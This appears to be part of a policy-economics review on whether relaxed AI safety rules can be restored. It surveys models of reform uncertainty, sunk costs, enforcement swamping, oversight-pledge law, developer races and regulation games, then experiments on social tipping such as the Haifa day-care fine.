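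### Uncertainty about who will gain

Uncertainty can keep a popular rule from being adopted, according to Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that would bring 60 of them a gain of $20 each and cost the other 40 $20 each. If all of them knew how they would fare, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose only 40 of the winners know that they will win. The remaining 60 people know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not who. Each of them expects an average loss of

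(40 × $20 − 20 × $20)/60 = $6.67

so all 60 vote against, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Nobody here is irrational or especially afraid of risk, and everybody knows that most people would be glad of the reform afterwards.

Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect and let an unpopular reform pass. But people then find out how they fare under it and can repeal it at the next vote. When they reject a reform, they learn nothing new, so they keep rejecting it. Over time, uncertainty therefore favors the status quo.

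As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policies. This fits the theory, but so would other explanations. For example, firms that had failed under free trade could no longer oppose it.

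*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on this work with the same main title, uses the original model to argue that reforms may be easier to sustain than the original work suggests. People move into the activities that a reform rewards, then vote to keep the reform even if they would have rejected it at the start with full information. The consultancy behaves in much the same way, but it lobbies instead of voting.

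For AI, the theory predicts that many useful safety rules will never be adopted, because developers and users cannot tell who will lose from them. It also implies that a relaxed rule should be easier to restore than it was to introduce, provided it worked well, because people who have lived under it know roughly how it affected them. This advantage may not last, however, because AI changes so quickly that experience with a rule for one generation of models may be little help in predicting whom it will harm in the next.

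### Sunk costs

*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes how firms often wait to invest until prices have risen well above their average costs, and later stay in business for long periods while losing money. Dixit's 1989 model of entry and exit, which needs only one firm, explains both behaviors by the value of waiting.

Suppose complying with a safety rule requires a testing team that costs 4 to build and 1 a year to run. The yearly benefit of complying, from avoided fines and cautious customers, fluctuates unpredictably by about 10% a year, and the interest rate is 2.5%. A developer that expected the benefit to stay at its current level would build the team if the benefit were above 1.10 (the running cost plus interest on the 4) and disband it if the benefit were below 1. With the fluctuations, Dixit's equations give thresholds of about 1.47 for building and 0.77 for disbanding.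 The developer delays building because the benefit might fall and the 4 would be wasted. Once it has a team, it tolerates losses because the benefit might recover and rebuilding would cost another 4.

When the benefit is between 0.77 and 1.47, the developer does whatever it did before. If the benefit falls from 1.2 to 0.7, a complying developer stops complying, and it does not resume when the benefit returns to 1.2. This example includes no mutual support, so hysteresis can occur even if *a* is zero. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the benefit becomes less predictable, which is a reason to expect sunk costs to matter in a field as unsettled as AI.

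Sunk costs make a developer less likely to drop safety work in a hard year, but they also delay the work's return if the developer does drop it. They matter much more for some rules than for others. Building secure facilities or a specialist team involves a large sunk cost, whereas publishing a report before each release involves almost none. If hysteresis came mainly from sunk costs, companies would resume commitments with low sunk costs sooner than those with high ones.

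### Too many violators to punish

As violations spread, each violator faces less risk of punishment, a feedback that Mark Kleiman named "enforcement swamping" in a 1993 paper. Raaj Sah's *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1991) had explored a related feedback in which people judge the risk of punishment by what happens to those around them. A crime wave lowers the risk they perceive, so crime can stay high after its original cause has gone.

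Suppose there are 20 developers, breaking a rule saves each of them 2 a year, and the fine is 10. The agency can complete two cases a year. With one or two violators, each is certain to pay 10, so breaking the rule loses money. With ten, each has a one in five chance of being fined, so the expected fine is 2, equal to the saving. With all 20 breaking the rule, the expected fine is only 1. If there are fewer than ten violators, their number shrinks to zero, and if there are more than ten, it grows to 20. The same agency with the same budget can therefore end up with full compliance or none, depending on how many developers break the rule at the start.

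The agency can maintain full compliance if it is able to complete only slightly more than one case every five years, because that is enough to deter a lone violator. Once everyone has stopped complying, it must complete more than four cases a year to restore compliance if it picks cases at random. It needs much less capacity if it announces the order in which it will pursue violators. The two developers at the top of the list are certain to be fined if they don't comply, so they comply, and the next two move to the top. If all the developers believe the threat, compliance returns without any more staff. This is the reasoning behind the dynamic concentration that Kleiman recommended.

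In the swamping model, a lapse in enforcement can cause a downward ratchet in compliance. A year of neglect may end compliance that the agency could otherwise have maintained indefinitely. The danger is greatest where violators far outnumber investigators, as with a rule that covers thousands of companies using AI to screen job applicants. Frontier developers, by contrast, are so few that a modest agency could watch all of them. A legislature could also respond to a wave of violations by giving the agency more money, which would weaken or remove the feedback.

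### A model of AI oversight law

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) derives hysteresis for AI oversight law and seems to be the only paper to do so with a formal model. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a firm that advises companies on compliance.

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override it. A customer cannot easily tell whether a supplier still employs people who can do this, because a good system rarely needs overriding. But the supplier can promise to pay several times the customer's loss if its work fails, which a supplier without capable staff could not afford to do. This promise is meaningful only if courts will enforce it. Since 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

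Bauer assumes that courts would accept the maintenance of human oversight as a legitimate interest, but only where large pledges can in fact sustain it. This creates a circle. Large pledges sustain oversight only if customers expect courts to enforce them, and courts enforce them only if they sustain oversight. If m is the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce, then in the next period it becomes

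m′ = 1 + λF(m)

Here F(m) is the share of cases in which a pledge of m times the loss is large enough to distinguish capable suppliers from the rest, and λ is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognize the interest. A fixed point is a value of m that reproduces itself. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, based on a case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate of four times the normal one. This gives two stable fixed points, at 1 (where courts enforce only compensation for the loss) and 4, and an unstable one at 1.77. If m starts above 1.77, it rises to 4, and if it starts below, it falls to 1.

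Losing insurance can push m across the watershed, because a supplier's pledge is worth no more than the supplier and its insurers can pay. In January 2026, insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI. Bauer simulates a withdrawal of cover that cuts suppliers' ability to pay from 5 times the loss to 1.5. By the third period, m has fallen below the watershed of 1.77. If cover returns after 20 periods, m does not recover and is 1.00 thirty periods later. If cover returns after one period, m has fallen only to 2.51 and climbs back to 4. A withdrawal that leaves suppliers able to pay more than 1.77 times the loss does no lasting harm, however long it continues.

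The model also has folds at two values of a different quantity, c, which is the average multiple that a pledge must reach to be informative. In the baseline, c is 2.13. It rises if failures become harder to prove, or if the people checking an AI system's work rely on the same underlying model. Large pledges collapse when c passes 3.05 and would return only if c fell below 1.66. Bauer notes that c cannot fall that far, because some failures would have to be provable with complete certainty. Lowering c therefore cannot reverse the collapse, so strictly speaking it would not count as hysteresis.

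Bauer calibrated these values from legal sources and assumed types of case, not from data on contracts or judgments. In alternative calibrations, the watershed ranges from 1.62 to 2.20. No court is known to have recognized maintaining oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it could remove the upper stable state in the country where the ruling is made. Bauer also assumes that courts that recognize the interest enforce the maximum multiple. If they enforced only the multiple that the market expected, the watershed would disappear.

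Random changes in contract practice can also move expectations from compensation back to the watershed. In Bauer's model this takes hundreds of millions of periods on average at a noise level of 0.1, about 300 at 0.2 and about 10 at 0.35. Nobody has measured the real level. A clear statement from an appeal court could also lift expectations above the watershed at once. Suppliers might avoid the problem by writing the pledge as a price adjustment, which English courts do not review as a penalty, so they would pay at most for redrafting.

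Compensation is stable under all of the model's settings, while large pledges are stable only under some, which suggests that moving from large pledges to compensation is easier than moving back. In the English calibration, however, noise would dislodge compensation sooner than large pledges. Bauer finds only one stable state for the United States, where courts compare agreed damages with the loss alone, so the model predicts no hysteresis there.

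### Legal locks

A law can make a decision harder to reverse than it was to take, even without feedback among developers. Pierson explains that designers of institutions often do this deliberately because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. Constitutions that only a supermajority can amend are an example.

The US Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes it hard to restore some rules once they are removed. Under the Act, Congress can cancel a recently issued federal agency rule by a joint resolution, which the president normally has to sign. The agency may not then reissue the rule, or issue one that is "substantially the same," unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The Senate can approve the resolution by a simple majority after limited debate, but the authorizing law would be ordinary legislation, and ending debate on that usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Fifty-one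 senators can therefore help remove a rule that would usually take 60 to restore, even if neither competitive pressure nor the threatened penalty has changed.

It is unclear how strictly the Act limits agencies from reissuing a canceled rule, because it does not define "substantially the same" and courts have given little guidance. In 2017, Congress canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The Commission issued a different version in 2020 because an older statute still required such a rule.

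The Act covers federal agency rules, not statutes, presidential orders or company commitments. It should clearly produce a downward ratchet for agency rules. The Senate's 60-vote hurdle instead protects federal statutes, because repeal normally has to clear it too. A safety rule written by Congress should therefore be harder to remove than the same rule written by an agency, and an agency rule that Congress has canceled should be especially hard to restore.

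### The upward ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew largely through emergencies. It took on new powers in the two world wars and the Great Depression, and afterwards gave up many but not all of them. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages, and they still do. Agencies and beneficiaries defend the new arrangements, but Higgs put particular weight on beliefs, because people who have lived with a government power come to regard it as normal.

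Applied to AI, Higgs's ratchet predicts that an accident would lead to strict rules, some of which would outlast the alarm. But the ratchet concerns the power of government, which can grow while safety rules weaken. During the First World War, for example, Britain relaxed its limits on factory working hours while the state took control of much of the economy. If a government saw AI as a contest with a foreign rival, it might respond to a crisis by financing and directing developers and exempting them from tests that slowed them down.

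The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the standing rules of US agencies, grew from under 10,000 pages in 1950 to more than 180,000 by 2020. Agencies write new rules when new problems arise and seldom remove old ones. This growth is good evidence that governments add rules faster than they remove them, but the total can rise while particular rules disappear for good. Page counts also don't measure whether people comply with the rules.

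In *How long do policy changes matter* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. Policies on either side of a close vote should be similar on average, so later differences are probably due to the vote itself. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad.

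This suggests that adopted laws last, but also that absent ones stay absent. A policy that nearly half the voters supported might be expected to pass within another attempt or two. If most of the rejected policies had done so, the gap would have closed within a few decades. Its persistence looks more like two persistent states than an upward ratchet, which would have carried the rejected policies into law as well. However, a rejected policy may differ from a repealed one because people have never lived under it. Comparing only close votes on repeal would be a better test of whether lost rules return.

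## Game-theory models of AI competition and regulation

Several game-theory models represent AI developers directly, and most are used to study whether competition leads developers to neglect safety. Often it does, a result known as a race to the bottom. A race to the bottom can occur in a model with only one stable outcome, whereas hysteresis requires at least two, which only some of these models have.

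### Safe and unsafe developers in a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers to dominate a field of AI. The race takes W rounds of work. Each round brings in revenue b, which the two share according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p_r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing for that round. A third kind of developer starts out safe, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more.

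In a short race, the prize is so large that we can ignore the rest. Averaged over the rounds, two safe developers expect B/2W each. Two unsafe ones expect (1 − p_r)sB/2W each, because they finish s times sooner but may lose it all. They would therefore do better if both were safe whenever

p_r > 1 − 1/s

However, an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. Allowing for this, Han and colleagues find that safe conduct prevails in the long run only if

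p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk of a setback is below 33%, developers are reckless and better off for it. If it is above 78%, they are mostly safe without regulation. In between, they would all gain from being safe but mostly aren't, so this is where regulation helps. With more than two teams, the middle range extends upward and replaces the range where developers are mostly safe without regulation, because a single reckless team can win the race.

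In a long race, the prize is too remote to matter much, and sanctions can do harm. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, a 10% risk of a setback and a 60% chance of being caught in each round, two safe developers each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn about 1.15. But an unsafe developer whose rival is safe earns only 0.86, so safe conduct spreads and everyone earns less than if all were unsafe. If the chance of being caught falls to 20%, unsafe conduct spreads instead and developers average 1.73. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

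This conclusion depends heavily on the model's definition of welfare as the developers' average payoff. Setbacks harm the developer that causes them or, in an extension, the other participants in the race. The model doesn't include harm to the public. It can show when safety rules harm developers more than they benefit them, but a government would also want to know how the public would be affected before it reduced monitoring.

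In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, raising the maximum risk above the 78% threshold made no detectable difference to how people played. This is some evidence against the threshold.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) propose letting developers in a short race choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Peers or a government would punish only those that sign and then break the agreement. This approach gave good results in all the short races they considered, including those in which punishing every risk-taker would have done harm. Such an agreement might also help restore a lost rule, because it lets rivals change their conduct together.

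For the original race, Han and colleagues report how often each kind of conduct occurs in the long run, and this average is the same wherever the population starts. Their payoffs nevertheless imply two stable outcomes in many short races. When s = 1.5, a lone unsafe developer does worse than the safe ones around it if the risk of a setback is above about 67%, so a safe population stays safe. But a lone safe developer among unsafe ones almost never wins the prize, so an unsafe population also stays unsafe unless a setback is nearly certain. The starting point does not affect the long-run average because, as in the compliance model, random changes eventually move the population from one outcome to the other, though this may take a very long time.

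### Users and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds two populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In the main numerical example, a user gains 4 from a safe system and gains less, or may even lose, from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 from each sale, pays 0.5 to make the system safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator catches it selling an unsafe one. A regulator receives 4 in funding when users adopt AI, and pays 0.5 to enforce the rules and another 0.5 to punish an offender.

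In the basic model, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so they stop enforcing them. Developers then stop making safe systems, and users adopt AI only if they benefit from it even when it is unsafe. Heavier fines make no difference because nobody imposes them. The result is a race to the bottom, with the same stable outcome from any starting point.

Suppose governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Regulators start enforcing the rules, and developers start to comply. Once nobody is left to catch, enforcement lapses, unsafe developers reappear and the cycle begins again. With a net reward of 1.5 for each offender caught, the cycle is centered on two thirds of developers being safe and one third of regulators enforcing. The safety rule repeatedly collapses and recovers without outside help, which is the opposite of hysteresis. This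 happens only while users keep adopting AI. If unsafe AI harms users and too few of them trust it at the start, they all abandon it, leaving regulators with no reason to enforce the rules and developers with no reason to follow them.

Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is a good one, so a regulator that stops enforcing the rules loses its funding. If enforcement costs 0.5, the usual outcome is trust, enforcement and safe development. If it costs 5, which is more than the funding, safe development does not become established. Even at the lower cost, when developers are safe, the funding covers enforcement only if at least one user in eight is willing to adopt AI under a good regulator.

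Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, replace the regulators with a fixed penalty for unsafe development and model the users in more detail. Each user meets the same developer repeatedly. Some users always adopt its product and some never do. Others check whether it was safe, which lowers their payoff, and stop using it if it wasn't. Some of these check less often once a developer has been safe for several rounds, and Bashir and colleagues define trust as this reduction in checking.

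Three simple outcomes can be stable in this model. Safe AI that everyone adopts is stable if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety. Unsafe AI that nobody adopts is stable if unsafe AI harms users. Unsafe AI that everyone adopts is stable if it still benefits users and the penalty is less than the cost of safety. The first two conditions can hold together, in which case the starting point determines which of those two outcomes the industry reaches.

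We can see why by considering only the users who always adopt AI and those who never do. Suppose safety costs a developer 0.5, the penalty is 1, and an unsafe product harms a user one fifth as much as a safe one benefits them. Developers gain from being safe if more than half of users adopt AI, because an unsafe developer with no customers pays no penalty. Users gain from adopting it if more than one in six developers is safe. Safety by developers and adoption by users therefore support each other, whereas in the illustrative compliance model the mutual support was among developers alone.

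User checks on developers can make up for weak penalties if the cost of checking is low enough. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with a penalty of only 0.1, well below the 0.5 cost of being safe. When the checking cost was low, all the developers became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed their checks and developers took advantage. At a checking cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned AI.

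In another version, the users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. Safe development persisted at a checking cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. But when they tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Experimentation kept a few vigilant users in the population, which was enough to make unsafe development less profitable.

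### Two firms deciding when to launch

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model safety as a choice of when to launch. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch now, or test for one period and launch in the next if the test finds nothing wrong. A firm that launches an unsafe product pays for part of the harm and then withdraws it. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards. The firms use similar methods, so if one product is unsafe, the other probably is too.

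Suppose the market is worth 100 in each period, and an unsafe product costs the firms 100 if it serves the whole market or 50 if it serves half. There is a 40% chance that both products are safe, a 50% chance that neither is, and a 5% chance for each firm that only its own is safe. Tests are perfectly reliable. If a firm that launches first keeps 70% of the market, its expected profits over the two periods are as follows.

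| The firm's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 25 | 17 |
| Launch now | 23 | 20 |

Each firm does better to wait if its rival waits and to launch if its rival launches. Both waiting and both launching are therefore stable outcomes, although both firms prefer the first. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first firm to launch would keep more than 75% of the market, launching now is better whatever the rival does, and the race is the only stable outcome. If it would keep less than 62.5%, both firms wait.

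The feedback in this example comes from how the firms divide the cost of an accident. A firm that launches alone bears the whole expected first-period loss of 10, while two firms that launch together lose 5 each. This split seems reasonable if half the customers means half the harm, but less so for a catastrophe that a single copy of a model could cause. If each firm had to pay the full 100 for its own unsafe product however many customers it had, the race would not be stable in this example at any market share.

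Competition can also make firms wait when both would earn more if they both launched. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and tests detect only three quarters of unsafe products. A firm that launches first now keeps 60% of the market. If both firms launch at once, they expect 10 each, and if both wait, about 7 each. If only one launches, it expects 4, while the other expects 16 because it learns from its rival's experience at no cost. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait.

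Choi and colleagues describe this as insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only when judged by the firms' combined profits. If an accident would do great harm to the public and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off when both firms wait. In that case, they recommend making firms liable for more of the harm and reducing the advantage of launching first. If those measures aren't enough, they suggest regulating launches directly, as the EU's AI Act does.

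In the compliance model's terms, mutual support is positive in the first example and negative in the second. The sign depends on whether a firm learns more from its own tests or from watching its rival. When its own tests are more informative, a rival's early launch makes a firm more eager to launch too, which makes two stable outcomes possible. Better testing is desirable, but it may also make the industry's conduct depend more on its history.

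### Weak rules that make products less safe

In the previous models, developers either follow a rule or break it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider how strict the rule is and whom it binds. In their model, an upstream firm moves first, building a general-purpose AI model that a downstream firm adapts for a particular use, such as healthcare. Each firm can improve the product's performance and safety at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement. The firms share the revenue, which increases with both performance and safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both.

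In the simplest example, the firms split the revenue equally and care about performance and safety equally. Without regulation, the upstream firm raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the downstream firm raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.375.

Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to ensure a safety level of at least 0.4, below the 0.5 the product already has. The upstream firm can now stop working on safety, because it knows the downstream firm will have to make up the difference. The downstream firm does only what the law requires, so safety falls to 0.4. The upstream firm's profit rises slightly, to about 0.39, while the downstream firm's falls to about 0.23. In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

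Rules that bind both firms can do much better. If the upstream firm must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each firm's profit rises to about 0.44. Both firms already wanted to invest more in safety, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak downstream rules can backfire by displacing voluntary safety whenever costs are quadratic and improving performance or safety doesn't make the other too much more expensive. A rule that binds only the upstream firm does not backfire. The model has one firm at each stage, so it leaves out competition between developers. It also assumes that firms obey the rule or leave the market, and that customers pay more for safer products. If customers paid nothing for safety, firms would not provide any voluntarily, and a weak rule would have none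 to displace.

In this model, a government that restores rules gradually could reduce safety if it starts cautiously, with a mild requirement on the companies that use AI and none on the companies that build it. People might then wrongly conclude that regulation doesn't work.

### What happens when conditions return

In their main analyses, Han and colleagues, Alalawi and colleagues, Bashir and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Laufer and colleagues never worsen conditions and then restore them to test whether safety returns. Bauer does this in a liability model, but that model covers contracts and courts rather than a race between developers.

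We can work out the probable outcomes of four of the models from their payoffs. The results below assume that developers and users respond to what others are currently doing and change their conduct one at a time.

| Model | Condition that changes | Safe conduct is lost when | Safe conduct returns when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, short race, s = 1.5 | Risk of a setback | It falls below about 67% | It is close to 100% |
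| Bashir and colleagues, unsafe AI harms users | Penalty for unsafe development, if users don't check | It falls below the cost of safety | No penalty is high enough |
| Choi and colleagues, first example | Share of the market that the first firm keeps | It rises above 75% | It falls below 62.5% |
| Laufer and colleagues, simplest example | Minimum safety for the downstream firm | It rises above 0.375 | It falls below 0.375, or rises to 0.5 |

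The first three rows show hysteresis or something stronger. In the short race, developers become unsafe if the risk of a setback drops from 80% to 60%. If the risk then returns to 80%, a developer that becomes safe on its own still loses the race. About 43% of developers would have to become safe together before the rest gained by following them.

In the model by Bashir and colleagues, no penalty can restore safety once users have left, because a developer without customers has nothing to gain from being safe. Lowering the cost of checks doesn't help either, because users have to try a product before they can check it, and they expect to be harmed. A higher penalty does reduce the share of users who must return at the same time for safety to recover. With a safety cost of 0.5, that share is half at a penalty of 1 and a quarter at a penalty of 2. A government could also arrange for a trusted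 body to test products before anyone uses them, but the model leaves this out.

Hysteresis in the launch model depends on what each firm expects. The model covers a single product, so we have to imagine the firms playing it again with each new generation, each expecting its rival to do what it did last time. If the first firm had been keeping 80% of the market and that share fell to 70%, both would go on launching early. But when launching early and waiting are both stable, Choi and colleagues mostly assume that the firms choose whichever is better for both. They would then start waiting again as soon as the share fell below 75%, and there would be no hysteresis. The theory doesn't explain how rivals would coordinate in this way.

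The model of downstream rules has no hysteresis. Safety drops suddenly when the minimum passes 0.375, but it recovers at the same point if the regulator lowers the minimum again.

All these models concern companies and the people who buy from them or regulate them. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives a qualitative account of states using causal loops, which are chains of causes that lead back to their starting point. In this account, mistrust between states erodes their agreements. If weaker agreements then lead to more mistrust, this feedback could produce hysteresis. But a causal loop without numbers can't show whether the feedback is strong enough to create a second stable state, or how much trust it would take to restore an agreement.

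## Experiments and statistical tests of tipping in human groups

An experimenter can change a rule, change it back, and see whether people return to their earlier behavior. The game theorists did not test this, and few experimenters have. The best-known experiment with a real rule took place at day-care centers.

### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. These centers dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The other four centers never had a fine.

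Each of the six centers averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine, 12 during its first four weeks and between 18 and 19 after that. In the four weeks after the fine ended, the average was still nearly 19. At the other four centers, the average fell gradually from 10 to 8.

The official rules were the same in the last four weeks as in the first four, but parents were late more than twice as often in the last four. That looks like hysteresis, though oddly it followed an increase in enforcement, which damaged an unwritten rule that had been working tolerably well without it. Gneezy and Rustichini never brought the fine back or tried a bigger one, so we don't know how much enforcement it would have taken to restore punctuality. Four weeks is also a short time to wait for a recovery, although parents had adjusted to the fine in about that time.

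Whether this was hysteresis depends on why the parents changed. They may have learned that the penalty for lateness was mild. A parent who was often late might have feared that the center would expel the child, and the fine suggested that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Parents still knew this after the fine was abolished, so the conditions that mattered were never restored. Gneezy and Rustichini also raise the possibility that parents' choices reinforced one another. A parent who is the only one late keeps a teacher at work, while a parent who is late along with five others adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden. Punctuality and lateness could then both be stable, and the fine would have tipped parents from one to the other, which is hysteresis in the full sense. Or the fine may have led parents to see the teacher's patience as a service rather than a favor, and they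 went on using it when its price fell to zero. The data can't show which explanation is right.

The effect is far from universal. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 municipal centers in January 2013. The comparison is between two years in one town, so other things may have contributed. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the burden on staff. It set fines that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents there had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst that could happen, which fits the first explanation of what went wrong in Haifa. In online surveys that describe a similar fine, respondents say they would be late less often,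 and they go back to their original answers when the fine ends. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* that actual drivers, in Israel and elsewhere, run far fewer red lights when the fine goes up.

A laboratory test suggests why the results vary. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. On average, people performed equally well whether the contract set no fine, a small fine or one proportional to the harm. But fines made people who cared about others less likely to do the work, and selfish people more likely to. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that nobody could regard it as payment for the partner's trouble, the people who cared about others complied more.

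### Incentives that rise and fall

Coordination games allow a cleaner reversal of conditions. In a minimum-effort game, each member of a group decides how hard to work and bears the cost, while everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. As long as effort costs less than it can bring in, each member does best by matching whoever works least. The group is therefore stable both when everyone works hard and when everyone is idle. This is an extreme form of mutual support, since a single member who stops working removes everyone else's reason to work.

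Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, predicted when a coordination game should show hysteresis and confirmed the predictions in the laboratory. How people played a game depended heavily on the games they had played before it.

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, set the same kind of game in an imaginary company. While the reward for coordinating was low, groups typically slid into low effort. A higher reward improved coordination, and when Brandts and Cooper later cut it, effort hardly changed. The compliance model predicts the same result for a temporary rise in enforcement. It also predicts that a stronger push works faster, but large increases in the reward did no better than small ones. Perhaps the increases worked because everybody saw the reward change at the same moment and expected the others to respond.

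Punishment can also help a group coordinate more efficiently. In *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) let group members penalize one another, at some cost to the punisher, and efficiency rose substantially. Letting members communicate instead produced no permanent improvement, which suggests that rivals may struggle to restore a lost rule just by discussing it.

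The result of the longest of these experiments was closer to a delay than to hysteresis. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, gave each of 286 people 100 points a day for 28 days and put them in new groups of six each day. If a group gave up 300 points between them, its members kept the rest. If it fell short, they risked losing the rest. For about half of the participants, the probability of this loss was 90% for the first 14 days and 60% afterwards. The others faced the reverse.

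When the risk rose, contributions jumped at once to 52 points, the same as among people who had faced the high risk from the start. When it fell, people used to the high risk gave 49 points, compared with 47 for those who had faced the low risk all along, and then gave about a third of a point less each day. At that rate, the extra contributions last about eight days. Cooperation therefore rose faster than it faded, which is encouraging for safety rules. Less encouragingly, 82% of groups reached the target under the high risk if it came first, but only 67% did if it came after two weeks of low risk. The two versions ran in different months and lost different numbers of participants, so the order may not fully explain this difference.

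Nobody seems to have run the obvious and inexpensive experiment of establishing a sanction that works, removing it until compliance collapses, and then bringing it back at different strengths to measure how strong it has to be to restore compliance.

### How groups leave a convention

Some researchers have used experiments to look for the tipping point. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

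In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of people switched, and in at least two of these groups everyone did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter was enough, even though neither name was better and people should want to match the majority, because participants behaved as though they remembered only their last dozen or so encounters. Occasionally someone met the confederates several times in a short period, concluded that the new name was winning, and switched, which made the next such run more likely. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. It doesn't apply to a costly safety rule. In one example from the compliance model,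 three quarters of developers had to comply before the rest gained by joining them.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups stuck in a norm that had become harmful. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, students met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, students began to earn more from green, until all of them would have been better off if the whole group had switched. Paired students who chose different colors each paid a penalty, which was larger the fewer people in the group shared their choice, so whoever switched first paid the most.

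According to the threshold model that Andreoni and colleagues tested, the share that must switch before the rest gain by following is

0.5 − 0.5 × (gain from the better color ÷ largest penalty)

For example, if the gain is 14% of the largest penalty, the threshold is 43%. The model predicted that groups would escape if the threshold was below about 35% and stay stuck if it was higher. Each condition had six groups.

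| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Large gain | 30% | 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Baseline plus an opinion poll | 43% | 5 |
| Baseline plus information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 |
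| Faster feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 |

The poll is the most interesting result for restoring a rule. It was non-binding and changed no payoffs, yet five of six groups escaped with it, while none had without it. The same incentives could therefore support either color, which is good evidence of bistability. The poll may have worked where communication failed in the minimum-effort game because a large enough minority was sufficient here, whereas a single holdout ruins a minimum-effort game.

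Students who could set the penalty themselves made their situation worse by raising it over time, apparently to avoid the costs of a transition. They were especially likely to raise it after paying heavily for a mismatch. Most students who led a change lost money, even when the change succeeded. Rewarding leaders produced some in every group, but half of the groups still did not follow them.

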